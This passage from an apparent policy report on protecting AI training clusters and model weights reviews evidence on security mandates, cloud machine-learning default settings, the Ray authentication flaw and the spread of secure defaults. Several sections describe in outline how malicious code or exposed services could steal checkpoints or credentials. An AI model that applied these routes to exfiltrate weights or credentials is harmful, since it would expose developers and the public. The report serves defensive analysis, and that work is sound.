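Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, come closest to testing a purchasing condition. From 2011 the federal government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records. To receive the money, a hospital had to attest, as under a government contract, that it made "meaningful use" of the records. The first stage of meaningful use included analysing security risks and correcting the problems found.

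Kwon and Johnson paired hospitals that attested with similar hospitals that did not, then compared how breaches changed in each group over time. This deals with much of the selection problem. In the invented example above, the careful firms would have had few incidents before and after they got a certificate, so the method would correctly show no effect. The method still assumes that breaches would have changed similarly in both groups without attestation. That would be false if, for instance, hospitals attested just as they hired a better security team.

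The results differed by type of breach:

- **External breaches**, such as hacking, fell soon after attestation but did not continue to improve the following year.
- **Accidental breaches by staff** rose at first and fell in the longer run.
- **Malicious breaches by staff** showed no link with attestation.

The early rise in accidents may reflect staff making mistakes with unfamiliar systems, or hospitals noticing more of the mistakes they were already making. Researchers who stopped after a year would have concluded that the policy was partly harmful.

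The result for malicious staff is the most relevant to protecting model weights. A risk analysis and a signed statement do little to stop an insider who already has access. The study does not show that stricter controls would also fail, because the first stage did not require measures such as two-person approval.

#### Voluntary and required spending

Another hospital study helps explain why the same rule can work in one place and not in another. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that organisations that invested in security before suffering a failure went longer without one than those that invested afterwards. But the benefit of early investment was smaller when outside pressure had prompted it. Organisations under pressure may choose whatever satisfies the regulator rather than the measures they most need. They may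 also differ from organisations that invest voluntarily in ways the study could not measure.

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 recorded breaches. They used traits such as size, age and ownership to separate hospitals that built security into their work from those that adopted it mostly for show. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. Hospitals that integrated it deeply into their routines had fewer breaches, but only after some time. These traits are an indirect measure of whether a hospital takes security seriously, which weakens the study.

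For a training cluster, the equivalent of buying technology for show would be a system that requires two approvals to copy the weights, when colleagues approve every request without reading it. An assessor who checked only that the system existed would pass it.

### What full compliance leaves open

The hospital studies mostly measure what happens when organisations comply to varying degrees. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, examined what could still go wrong in an organisation that complied perfectly. They studied three American standards, which cover federal tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid.

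Six researchers read the standards line by line and identified 148 security issues that could remain even if an organisation followed every requirement exactly. Stevens and colleagues then had experts who worked with the standards assess 49 of these issues. The experts confirmed that 36 existed in their own organisations and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

The grid standard's patching rule shows how a compliant organisation can remain exposed. It gives operators up to 35 days to evaluate a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk. An operator could leave a known flaw unpatched for 70 days, or longer with a plan, without breaking the rule.

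The study did not measure breaches, so it cannot show that any of the 148 issues led to one. The experts also saw only a third of the issues, and they came from a small number of organisations. The researchers judged the standards as literal checklists, which is harsher than judging them as a good security team would use them. But compliance experts confirmed that organisations often use them as checklists, and a supplier that wants to spend as little as possible has an incentive to do the same.

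Stevens and colleagues also found no clear procedure for reporting a flaw in a standard. Software companies usually have a contact for people who find security flaws, but the bodies behind these standards varied in how well they responded to reports. This would be a serious problem for a first standard on training clusters, which will contain mistakes. An agency that writes such a standard into contracts could name an office to receive reports and set a date for each revision.

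*Above and Beyond*, a follow-up study by Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), looked at organisations in sectors such as electricity, healthcare and finance that add their own security measures where compliance programmes fall short. These additions make the effect of a standard harder to measure, because a compliant company may owe its good record to measures the standard didn't require.

### Orders to federal agencies

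The clearest evidence that a mandate can change practice quickly comes from inside the US government. A 2014 law lets the Department of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must follow. They do not apply to Pentagon or intelligence systems. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, now issues the directives and checks compliance.

#### Web encryption and forged email

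BOD 18-01, issued in October 2017, required agencies to encrypt connections to all their public websites within 120 days and to adopt the strictest DMARC setting for email within a year. DMARC is a public record that specifies how other mail systems should handle messages that falsely claim to come from a domain. Under the strictest setting, they should reject such messages.

Before the directive, about four in five federal domains had no DMARC record, according to the email security company Agari. By the deadline a year later, roughly three-quarters had the strictest setting. Most of the 500 largest American companies, which were under no such directive, still did not use that setting. Agencies and companies differ in other ways, too. For example, a company that uses many outside mailing services may find the setting harder to adopt. But so large a change within a year is hard to explain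 without the directive. Agari sells DMARC services, but anyone can check the records it counted.

The effect on web encryption is harder to isolate. The White House budget office had already told agencies in 2015 to encrypt all their public websites by the end of 2016. Encryption was also spreading across the web, helped by free certificates and browser warnings. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from under half to about two-thirds during 2017. Many agencies would have encrypted their sites without a new order, though perhaps later and less completely.

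Both results concern security practices rather than break-ins. DMARC stops an attacker from forging an agency's exact address, but the attacker can still register a similar one. Nobody appears to have shown that BOD 18-01 reduced break-ins at agencies.

#### Patching known flaws

BOD 22-01, issued in November 2021, covers flaws that attackers are already using. CISA publishes a list of these flaws with a deadline for fixing each one. Under the original terms, agencies normally had two weeks to fix a newly identified flaw and six months for most older ones.

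CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed the listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems facing the internet. The order probably does not account for all of this difference, since any sensible security team would prioritise flaws under attack. Comparing agencies with other organisations partly corrects for this. In 2024 the security ratings company Bitsight found that federal civilian agencies were 63 per cent more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. However, agencies may already have patched faster before 2021, so this comparison does not isolate the order's effect.

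Some agencies missed the deadlines and were hacked. In November 2022 CISA and the FBI described how hackers backed by the Iranian government had broken into a civilian agency through Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The hackers probably entered in February 2022, about two months after the deadline for fixing the flaw. They installed software to mine cryptocurrency and reached the server that controlled the network's accounts. In another agency, intruders used an old flaw that the security scanner had missed because the vulnerable software was in an unusual folder, so the agency may well have believed that it complied.

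#### Why a contract is a weaker instrument

An agency must follow a binding directive, whereas a supplier can refuse a contract, negotiate its terms or sell to other customers. CISA also deals with a fixed group of about 100 agencies, and the White House can question those that fall behind. A contracting officer may be unable to replace a supplier that breaks its contract.

The directives also covered things outsiders can easily check. Anyone can look up a DMARC record or test whether a website uses encryption, and CISA scans agencies' public systems for known flaws. Outsiders can't see who has permission to read a checkpoint, so a contract on training security needs evidence from inside the developer's systems.

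A directive can affect a supplier indirectly. BOD 22-01 applies to federal systems that a company hosts on an agency's behalf, so the agency must make sure its contract allows the flaws it covers to be fixed in time. The order does not cover a developer's own training cluster, because that is not a federal system. The success of these directives therefore shows that agencies can follow a short, specific requirement, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a developer would follow one in a contract.

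### Quasi-experiments on security rules

A quasi-experiment compares similar groups when an accident of timing or geography means that only some of them face a rule. The 2018 hospital study is one example. Another, published by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti in 2011, compared American states, which passed breach disclosure laws in different years. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6 per cent on average, a modest effect. They required companies to disclose breaches rather than adopt particular controls, but the study measured harm to people, which few others do.

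The British longitudinal survey could eventually add to this evidence, because one of its aims is to link organisations' security practices to later incidents, but its latest results mainly describe how practices change. Four in five businesses reported some kind of incident in 2025, so counting all incidents is a poor measure of serious break-ins, and researchers will need to focus on those that caused harm.

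Britain could also run a stronger test. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75 per cent discount on Cyber Essentials for small and medium-sized businesses on 3 November. More than 230 companies that have signed a security pledge can also refer groups of their suppliers for free certification. If the government offered the free places in a random order, it could compare early and late groups to find out how much certification itself reduces incidents. The announcement does not mention such a plan.

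### Training clusters and attackers backed by states

The evidence applies best to organisations that fine-tune small models on rented machines, because they face many of the attacks that Cyber Essentials addresses. A firewall rule could have protected the hijacked Ray servers, for example. A mandate requiring these organisations to close such gaps would probably prevent some compromises, but the size of the effect is unknown.

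State attackers also use simple methods when those are enough. Cyber Essentials began after British intelligence investigated attacks on several large organisations. Anne W writes that the attackers were capable but their techniques were not cutting-edge, and that at least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack. The Iranian break-in through Log4Shell is another example. Basic controls are therefore worth requiring of frontier developers too.

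A capable attacker who finds one route closed can look for another. Suppose a cluster has ten weaknesses, any of which would let an intruder in. A criminal tries one at random and moves on if it fails, while a state agency tries all ten. If the developer fixes nine, the criminal's chance of success falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent, but the agency still gets in. Studies that count weaknesses or ordinary incidents mostly show how well controls work against attackers like the criminal. The British purchasing rule itself states that Cyber Essentials does not address advanced, targeted attacks.

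Breach reports and insurance claims may also be poor measures of AI developers' security. Hospitals report breaches because the law requires it, and firms claim on insurance because they have lost money. The theft of model weights may lead to neither a report nor a claim, so a certified developer with no reported thefts might have failed to notice one.

There are also so few frontier developers that counting thefts would take far too long to show whether a requirement worked. Suppose 12 developers each have a 5 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in any year. The expected number of thefts over five years would be three, or 1.5 if a new requirement halved the risk. But even if the requirement did nothing, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no more than one theft.

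A government could learn more by hiring a team to carry out practice attacks, in which the team tries to reach a harmless file that resembles a checkpoint before and after a developer adopts a control such as two-person approval. If the developer introduced the control to its clusters at different times, in random order, the difference in the team's success between clusters with and without it would be reasonable evidence of the control's effect. The results would apply only to attackers about as capable as the team, and few hired teams have the money, time and intelligence sources of a leading state agency.

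## Default settings in cloud machine-learning services

A default setting takes effect without any action by the customer, whereas someone has to act on a contract term before it protects anything. If a cloud provider closed training jobs to the internet by default, every new customer who accepted the standard settings would be protected, even if they had never thought about it.

Providers also influence settings in other ways that are easy to confuse with defaults:

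- A recommendation leaves the setting as it is. In AWS's *Give SageMaker AI Access to Resources in your Amazon VPC*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises customers to create a private network for jobs on SageMaker, its machine-learning service. If a customer ignores the advice, the jobs reach stored training data over the internet.
- A template is a file of ready-made settings that customers copy. Any value in the template replaces the default.
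- A warning informs the user of a risk but lets the work continue.
- An enforced setting leaves the customer no choice. For example, AWS requires network isolation for training jobs that use products from its online marketplace.

### Why people keep them

Changing some default security settings takes a lot of effort. For example, customers can turn off internet access for SageMaker Studio, a browser-based workspace. But they then cannot run a notebook there until they set up either a gateway or private connections to the service, according to AWS's *Connect Studio notebooks in a VPC to external resources*.

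People also treat defaults as advice. A newcomer may reasonably assume that the provider chose a safe setting, but defaults do not always match the provider's own security advice. AWS lets notebooks connect directly to the internet by default, although its own security checks class this as a high-severity failure.

Other users don't know that the setting exists. Oligo Security, which sells security software, discussed the attacks on Ray clusters with industry experts and found that the experts didn't know about the interface the attackers were using.

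Engineers who know about a setting may still leave it alone for fear of breaking a job. A training run can last for months, and a new network rule could block a file it needs halfway through. This fear mostly preserves permissive defaults, because a strict default that blocks a job produces an error, which gives the user a strong reason to change the setting. Users may never look at a permissive default, since it produces no error.

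### What AWS, Google Cloud and Azure leave open

A SageMaker notebook is a rented machine on which researchers write and run code through a browser. Its users have root access (full administrator rights) by default, though customers have been able to turn it off since April 2019 (AWS, 2019). According to AWS's *Control root access to a SageMaker notebook instance*, data scientists try out many software packages and often need root access to install them. Even with root access off, setup scripts still run as root with all the permissions of the notebook's service account, so anyone who can edit and run those scripts can use those permissions.

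A service account is an identity for software rather than a person. AWS calls a training job's service account its execution role and uses it to reach the job's stored data. If a customer lets the AWS website create this role, the role comes with the AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy, according to AWS's *What are the minimum permissions that I need for Amazon SageMaker?*. AWS describes the policy as giving administrative permissions over all the customer's SageMaker resources and some access to related services. The policy also covers storage buckets with "sagemaker" in their name, including the one that AWS's Python toolkit creates by default. One job can therefore read another job's checkpoints if both use that default bucket.

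Notebooks and training jobs can both reach the internet by default. AWS's *Connect to Amazon SageMaker AI resources from within a VPC* says this lets customers download popular packages and work efficiently, but warns that malicious code in a package could access their data. Training jobs launched from Studio do not inherit its network settings, according to AWS's *Network management*. An engineer who closes Studio's network may not realize that they have to set these again for each job.

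The table compares the main defaults on the three largest clouds. The Google Cloud and Azure columns describe the settings as of 2025.

| Setting | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root access in notebooks | On | On | On |
| Service account | Full SageMaker access if the website creates the role | Broad editing rights for the standard machine account, except in organisations created since May 2024 | Workspace's own account has had a narrower role since November 2024 |
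| Public access to new storage | Blocked since April 2023 | Closed unless the customer opens it | Blocked since late 2023 |
| Internet access from training jobs | On | On | On |
| Encryption of stored files | On, with the provider's key | On, with the provider's key | On, with the provider's key |
| Log of who reads each stored file | Off | Off | Off |

All three providers now block public access to new storage by default, but leave root access and internet access on. This is probably because blocking public access to storage disrupts much less work than blocking internet access. Few customers want strangers to read their storage, while most researchers download packages every week.

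Microsoft has also announced that new virtual networks created on Azure after 31 March 2026 would no longer give machines a route to the internet by default. The change affects teams that build their own networks, since Azure's machine-learning workspaces have a separate network setting.

Default encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but the storage service decrypts a checkpoint for any account with permission to read it. If a customer does not choose a key for a training job, AWS encrypts the output with a default storage key that other AWS accounts cannot use. This can prevent accidental sharing with another company, but an intruder who takes over the customer's execution role can still read the file. A key that the customer manages adds a separate permission, which helps only if the customer withholds it from roles that do not need it.

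The default logging settings make a theft harder to investigate. All three clouds record administrative actions, such as creating a bucket, but record who read each file only if the customer turns that logging on. Read logs are large and cost money because a training job may read its data files thousands of times. A customer could spend much less by logging reads only in the bucket that holds checkpoints.

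### The metadata service that issues credentials

Software on a cloud machine needs credentials to use storage and other services. Permanent passwords in program files would be easy to steal, so cloud providers run a metadata service that issues temporary credentials for the machine's service account and replaces them frequently. The software requests them from the network address 169.254.169.254, which only works from inside the machine.

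In IMDSv1, the original version of AWS's instance metadata service, a single ordinary web request is enough to obtain a machine's credentials. An outsider cannot reach the service's address directly, but may be able to trick a program on the machine into fetching it and passing on the reply. For example, a web application that loads images from any address a visitor enters could return the credentials instead.

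The newer version, IMDSv2, requires software to get a token by sending a PUT request, then include that token in a header of each later request. The token lasts between one second and six hours. An outsider who tricks a program into fetching an address usually cannot make it send a PUT request or add the header. Google Cloud and Azure require a special header but no token, which also stops the simplest version of the trick.

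AWS's documents conflict on which version of the Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) new SageMaker notebooks require by default. *Amazon SageMaker Notebook Instances now support configuring and restricting IMDS versions* announced that the default would switch to version 2 on 31 August 2022. Yet *InstanceMetadataServiceConfiguration*, a technical reference from 2026, states that a notebook still accepts both versions if the customer does not choose one. Whatever the default, a company's administrators can enforce version 2 by blocking staff from creating notebooks that accept version 1.

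Neither version protects against malicious code that already runs on the machine, since that code can follow the same two steps as legitimate software.

### How several defaults expose a checkpoint

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on a managed service with default settings, and one of the job's software packages contains malicious code.

1. The package runs inside the training job and obtains the temporary credentials of the job's service account.
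2. The account has broad permissions, so the code can read checkpoints from earlier jobs in the same bucket.
3. The job has internet access, so the code can send copies to an outside server.
4. The cloud provider keeps no log of who read the files, so the engineer may never find out.

Closed storage and default encryption do not stop this theft, because the code uses an account that can read the files. A narrower role would limit the loss to the files this job needs, but those would probably include the current model's checkpoints.

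Network isolation alone would break the chain. According to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode*, isolation blocks all outbound calls from the training software and withholds AWS credentials from it. SageMaker uses the execution role outside the job to fetch the training data and save the results. Machines working on the same job can still communicate with each other, so isolation does not rule out training on several machines.

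Even with isolation, the malicious package could damage the model or plant a backdoor, because it runs in the training environment. The setting also covers only the training job, so the checkpoint would be exposed again if the engineer installed the same package in a notebook with internet access and a role with broad permissions.

### Ray, a framework without a password

Anyscale maintains the open-source software Ray and lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that use it in production. Ray has a web dashboard and a job interface through which users submit code to run on a cluster. Until November 2025, Ray had no option to require a password or other proof of identity for either one, so anyone who could connect to them could run code on the cluster.

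In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but disputed that the fifth, a lack of authentication, was a flaw. Bishop Fox, one of the firms that reported it, warned that the lack of authentication could give an attacker access to every machine in a cluster and possibly to their cloud credentials.

In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale explained why Ray lacked authentication. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so the company left protection to the surrounding network. It also feared that a password would create a "facade of security" that users would trust too much. But it acknowledged that authentication could be useful as an extra layer and promised to add it later. According to Oligo Security, adding authentication was also complex and could have broken existing software.

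Many security scanners skip flaws marked as disputed, so teams that scanned their systems may have received no alert. Ready-made templates on GitHub made Ray's dashboard listen on every network interface and forwarded its port, which could expose it to the internet. A team could copy such a template without knowing that Ray was designed for closed networks.

#### The attacks

Oligo Security traced the earliest malicious connection it found to 5 September 2023, before the researchers published the flaw. By March 2024 it had found hundreds of compromised clusters. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 315 affected hosts that month. Oligo also estimated that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. That figure is much less certain than the number of clusters because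 it includes machines the attackers may never have used.

The intruders mined cryptocurrency and stole password hashes. The clusters also exposed database passwords and access tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A Hugging Face token could let an attacker replace a company's published model with an altered one. Oligo Security warned that attackers could have stolen models or tampered with them during training, but described no confirmed case of either.

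Anyscale responded in March 2024 with a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet. It also noted that the clusters it hosts for paying customers already had authentication. This weakens its argument that a password would mislead users, although Anyscale also managed the rest of those customers' security.

In the second campaign, which Lumelsky and Elbaz reported in November 2025, the attackers used Ray's own scheduling tools to run their software on every machine in a cluster. They limited their processor use to about 60 per cent. They also hid their use of the accelerators, so Ray's dashboard showed them as idle.

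#### The later authentication option

Ray 2.52, released that same month, introduced token authentication, in which every machine and user needs the same secret token to connect. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) called the feature "opt-out", but it shipped switched off. VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, treated this default as a new vulnerability and scored its severity 9.3 out of 10.

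Another flaw put even a cluster on one person's laptop at risk. In versions of Ray before 2.52, a malicious web page could run commands on the computer of a developer who visited it. In August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws under attack and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. Saglam (2026) explained in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that updating to version 2.52 fixed the flaw and that token authentication, which was still optional, would also block this kind of attack.

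The default has since begun to change. In Ray 2.59, a program that starts a new cluster on one machine turns authentication on and creates a token if none exists. According to Ray's documentation from November 2026, engineers must still set up authentication manually on clusters of several machines, which large training runs need. If an engineer starts the main machine of such a cluster without a token, Ray logs a warning and runs without authentication. From version 2.61, according to Ray's development documentation, the main machine will not start without a token unless the engineer explicitly disables authentication.

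Anyscale was right that a token alone is not enough. Ray's tokens never expire, and anyone who has one can run any code. Ray also sends them unencrypted unless the user sets up encryption, so an eavesdropper could steal one. But both waves of attacks relied on clusters that accepted jobs from strangers, and requiring a token would have stopped that method.

### Which customers a new default reaches

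Beginners on managed services benefit most from secure defaults, because they usually accept the website's network settings and let it create their service accounts. They are also the least likely to know which permissions a job needs.

Teams that create machines from their own templates benefit less from new defaults, which do not change settings that the templates already specify. A template may also keep installing an old version of the software, so Saglam advises Ray users to check container images, long-lived notebooks and lists of fixed software versions. On Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, KubeRay (2025) added token authentication as an option that users enable in their configuration files.

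Existing machines may also keep their old settings. Notebooks created before June 2022 continued to accept the older metadata service, and AWS left customers to update them. Short-lived training jobs get a new default sooner because each run creates a new job.

Specialist GPU clouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, mainly rent out accelerators, either as bare machines or as clusters with a scheduler already installed. They offer fewer managed services than AWS, so more of the security depends on the software that customers install. Oligo Security lists Lambda among the cloud environments that attackers accessed in the Ray attacks. A stricter default in Ray would help Ray users on any cloud, including Lambda, where a stricter SageMaker default would have no effect. Specialist providers can still block incoming connections, give each customer a separate network and clear accelerators'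 memory between customers.

Frontier developers are the hardest to reach through defaults. They write their own configurations and can negotiate special arrangements with a cloud provider, so they have probably reviewed or replaced most standard settings on a large training cluster. Defaults may still matter on an individual researcher's notebook or laptop. A laptop may hold model weights or credentials for the main cluster, and the Ray flaw that CISA listed affected developers' own machines.

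#### Confidential computing

Azure and Google Cloud offer machines that shield data inside the accelerator as well as the main processor, but customers get this protection only if they choose one of those machines. The first such machines on both clouds each had one NVIDIA H100 accelerator, which is enough to fine-tune many small models but not to train a frontier model.

Making confidential computing the default would require suitable hardware as well as a new setting. The customer also has to check the machine's attestation (evidence of which software it started) before sending it the key that decrypts the model weights. A provider could automate this check, but the customer would then have to trust the provider's software, which confidential computing is partly meant to avoid.

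### The costs of strict defaults

Strict defaults break some legitimate work. Network isolation stops training software from downloading packages, reading storage directly or sending progress reports to an outside service. Two of AWS's ready-made training containers cannot run with network isolation because they need direct access to storage. Requiring a token in Ray affects every machine and user that connects to the cluster, and the software that monitors it.

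Each broken job can also lead to a call to the provider's support staff. AWS has a help page for notebooks that cannot train or deploy models when the customer has turned off direct internet access. Customers cannot change a notebook's network settings after creating it, so anyone who chooses the wrong settings has to replace the notebook.

Some users will look for the quickest way around a default setting that blocks their work. An engineer whose Ray cluster fails to start can turn authentication off with one setting on each machine, and may forget to turn it back on. A researcher who cannot install a package on a locked-down notebook may copy the work to a personal laptop, where the model weights have less protection.

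Providers defend permissive defaults mainly as convenient, as AWS does for root and internet access. AWS also points out that private networks take extra work and that customers can misconfigure them. This is a good argument against expecting beginners to build private networks, but a weaker one against network isolation, which takes a single setting to turn on.

Better design can reduce these burdens. Ray creates a token automatically in the simplest cases, and from version 2.61 its launch tool will copy the token to every machine it starts. Anyscale also chose to change the default for single machines first, giving larger users time to prepare. A cloud provider could let training jobs install packages from a copy it maintains while blocking other outbound traffic. A malicious package might still get in, but sending a checkpoint out would be much harder.

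Whether a strict default is worthwhile depends on how many customers need the open setting. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 teams use a service and 300 of them need internet access for their jobs. If a strict default makes each of those 300 teams lose half a day, they lose 150 working days in total. If it also cuts the yearly chance of a serious theft from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent for each of the other 700 teams, it prevents an average of 3.5 thefts a year. The default then saves more time than it takes up in the first year if each theft would lose customers more than about 43 working days. The provider has a conflict of interest, however, because it handles the complaints from the 300 teams while its customers bear most of the losses from theft.

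## Evidence that changed defaults change practice

Most customers who receive a secure default keep it, but new defaults spread slowly because they usually apply only to machines, storage and accounts created after the change. The evidence for both points comes from ordinary cloud computing, and there appears to be no published study of how a change of default affects AI training workloads. Most of the figures measure how systems are configured rather than how often they are broken into, and most come from companies that sell cloud services or security software.

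### AWS virtual machines and IMDSv2

AWS released IMDSv2, the safer version of its metadata service, in 2019, but machines still accepted the older version unless customers required the new one. The monitoring company Datadog has measured the share of its customers' virtual machines that accept only IMDSv2. Its *State of AWS Security* (2022) put the share at 7 per cent. Its *State of Cloud Security* put it at 21 per cent in the 2023 edition and 32 per cent in the 2024 edition.

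| Measured | All machines | Newly launched machines | Machines over a year old | Average across organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 7% | Not given | Not given | 11% |
| September–October 2023 | 21% | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| September 2024 | 32% | 42% | 10% | 47% |

The last column gives every organisation equal weight, so a company with 10,000 machines counts no more than one with ten.

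AWS changed its defaults in stages over the same period. Datadog and the cloud-security company Tamnoon give these dates:

- **Late 2022:** AWS let the makers of machine images, the templates from which machines start, require IMDSv2. It turned this on in its own Amazon Linux 2023.
- **November 2023:** Machines launched through the quick-start option on AWS's website began to accept only IMDSv2.
- **March 2024:** Customers could make IMDSv2 the default for all their new machines in a region, but had to choose this themselves.
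- **Mid-2024:** Newly released types of machine began to accept only IMDSv2.

The share tripled before AWS changed its website, when the only new default was in certain images. Datadog also credits growing awareness. The attack that IMDSv2 is meant to stop became well known through a breach at the bank Capital One, and security products, including Datadog's own, warn customers whose machines still accept the older version.

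Some practices that customers have to set up themselves spread almost as quickly. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) looked at organisations that use GitHub's automated pipelines to send software to AWS. The share whose pipelines log in only with temporary credentials rose from 37 per cent in 2024 to 54 per cent in 2026, or eight to nine points a year. The IMDSv2 figure rose by 14 points and then by 11, so most of that rise could have happened without new defaults. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of organisations and the second is a share of machines.

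The gap between new and old machines is better evidence that defaults change practice, because a new default applies only to new machines, while publicity and scanning tools apply to both. In 2024, new machines were about four times as likely as old ones to require IMDSv2, and the share of old machines requiring it had not risen since 2023. But teams that replace their machines often may also be better at security, which would explain some of the gap.

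Datadog's sample also changed, from just over 600 organisations in 2022 to thousands later. In 2023 they were all customers of its security product, which Datadog warned probably made the results look better than average. The 2024 sample added customers who buy only its monitoring or logging products. If those customers were less careful about security, the real improvement that year was larger than reported.

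In September 2024, ten months after AWS changed its website, 58 per cent of newly launched machines still accepted IMDSv1. One reason is that many companies use their own templates and images. About 22 per cent of organisations required IMDSv2 on none of their machines, and 23 per cent required it on all of them.

Fear of breaking something only partly explains why owners leave the older version, IMDSv1, switched on. Datadog found that 70 per cent of machines had used only IMDSv2 in the previous two weeks, but just 32 per cent required it. The owners of the remaining 38 per cent could apparently have switched IMDSv1 off without affecting their work. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because a two-week record could miss a program that runs once a month.

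Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, reports that one in two machines requires IMDSv2 and that older machines lag behind. The share rose by about 18 points in a year if this figure counts machines, but by only about three if it is an average across organisations, the measure Datadog used for its charts in 2024. The 2026 edition gives no figure. In *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2*, AWS still warns customers that machines from before mid-2024 may accept the older version.

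### Storage exposure around April 2023

AWS storage buckets have long been private when created, but a mistake in a bucket's permissions could open it to anyone. In 2018 AWS introduced a block on public access that overrides such mistakes, and since April 2023 it has turned the block on for every new bucket. Microsoft made a similar change on Azure in November 2023. Datadog measured both clouds before and after Microsoft's change.

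| | October 2022 | Autumn 2023 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS buckets with the block | 52% | 72% | 79% |
| AWS buckets open to the public | Not comparable | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Azure containers with the block | Not given | 21% or about 40% | 42% |
| Azure containers open to the public | Not given | 5% | 2.6% |

Use of the block on AWS rose by 20 percentage points in the year the new default took effect, but the default applied for only about half of that year. Use rose by only seven points in the first full year under the default and, according to Tafani-Dereeper, was levelling off by 2025. Many customers had evidently been enabling the block themselves, probably because of the many published leaks from open buckets.

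The share of buckets open to the public hardly changed. (Datadog reported 2 per cent in September 2022, but it defined a public bucket differently that year.) The default may still have prevented accidents, but it did not change older buckets, and customers who want a public bucket can turn the block off. Datadog excludes buckets set up as public websites, though some of the remaining public ones are presumably deliberate too. Datadog concludes that secure defaults are "extremely powerful", but its figures on AWS exposure do not show this.

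The Azure result looks stronger because the public share fell by almost half in the year of the change, but the 2023 report gives use of Azure's block as both "two out of five" and 21 per cent. If the true figure was about 40 per cent, use of the block barely rose, and something other than the default must explain most of the fall. Datadog also gives no earlier Azure figures, so the public share may already have been falling.

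An open bucket is only a risk if it holds something private. The security company Tenable scanned clouds between October 2024 and March 2025 and found sensitive data in about 9 per cent of publicly accessible storage, according to CIO Dive. ITPro reports that Tenable classed 97 per cent of that data as restricted or confidential, and that it included passwords and encryption keys. If the 9 per cent share also held for the 1.48 per cent of AWS buckets that Datadog found to be public, roughly one AWS bucket in 750 would expose sensitive data. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two companies scanned different customers. A developer with thousands of buckets could still have several that expose sensitive data, and a single exposed bucket containing checkpoints would be enough to leak a model.

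### Automatic multi-factor login at Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft have published figures on compromised accounts as well as settings. Both turned on multi-factor login, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, for customers who had not asked for it.

Google began automatically enrolling users in two-step verification (2SV) in 2021. In *Making you safer with 2SV*, it reported that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and required 2SV for 2 million YouTube creators. It credited the effort with a 50 per cent decrease in compromised accounts.

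Press reports disagree about what Google compared. TechTarget quotes the company describing a decrease "among those users", which suggests it compared the same accounts before and after enrolment. SC Magazine's *Google mandatory two step verification cut compromises in half* reports that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled accounts.

A before-and-after comparison would include the effect of anything else that changed, such as better filtering of fraudulent email. HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) explains that Google enrolled only accounts that were suitably set up, so a comparison with other accounts would suffer from selection bias, as the Cyber Essentials insurance figures did. Google also did not disclose how many accounts were compromised, according to Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account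 breaches in half*. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell how many break-ins the 50 per cent represents, or whether the compulsory rule for creators worked better than automatic enrolment.

Microsoft's version, called security defaults, requires multi-factor login and blocks older login methods that don't support it. Early in the rollout, Microsoft had turned it on for more than 60,000 new customer organisations, and only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to write their own login rules with a more advanced tool. Microsoft later reported that 94 per cent of 20 million customers on free accounts kept the protection on. This is the best available figure for how often customers keep a secure default. But the extra login step takes only a few seconds, so the figure may overstate how many researchers would keep a default that blocked their package downloads.

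When the choice was left to customers, fewer were protected. In autumn 2023, Datadog found that 31 per cent of the AWS users in its sample who could log in to the website with a password did not have multi-factor authentication. Those users belonged to organisations that had bought a security product, so the share was probably higher among AWS customers in general.

In May 2022 Microsoft said that the more than 30 million organisations then using security defaults experienced 80 per cent less compromise than its customers overall. Those organisations were mostly newer, because Microsoft had not applied the default to anyone who joined before October 2019. If they were also smaller, size alone could account for much of the difference. If each account had a 0.1 per cent chance of compromise in a month, an organisation with 10 accounts would have about a 1 per cent chance of losing at least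 one, while an organisation with 1,000 accounts would have a 63 per cent chance. However, Microsoft's customers overall include the protected organisations, so the gap between protected and unprotected ones must be wider than 80 per cent.

Microsoft announced at the same time that it would extend the default to older customers who had never changed their security settings. This allowed a much better test, since Microsoft could compare those customers before and after the change with others still waiting for it. Microsoft does not appear to have published such a comparison.

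Both companies measured real compromises, but of user accounts rather than training clusters. Attackers often enter a cloud with a stolen login, and the same protection on a researcher's account would make that harder. It would not stop malicious code already running inside a training job. Attackers also adapt, and Datadog describes intruders who get past some forms of multi-factor login by relaying the victim's login through a fake page or tricking the victim into approving a malicious application.

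### How a new default spreads through old machines

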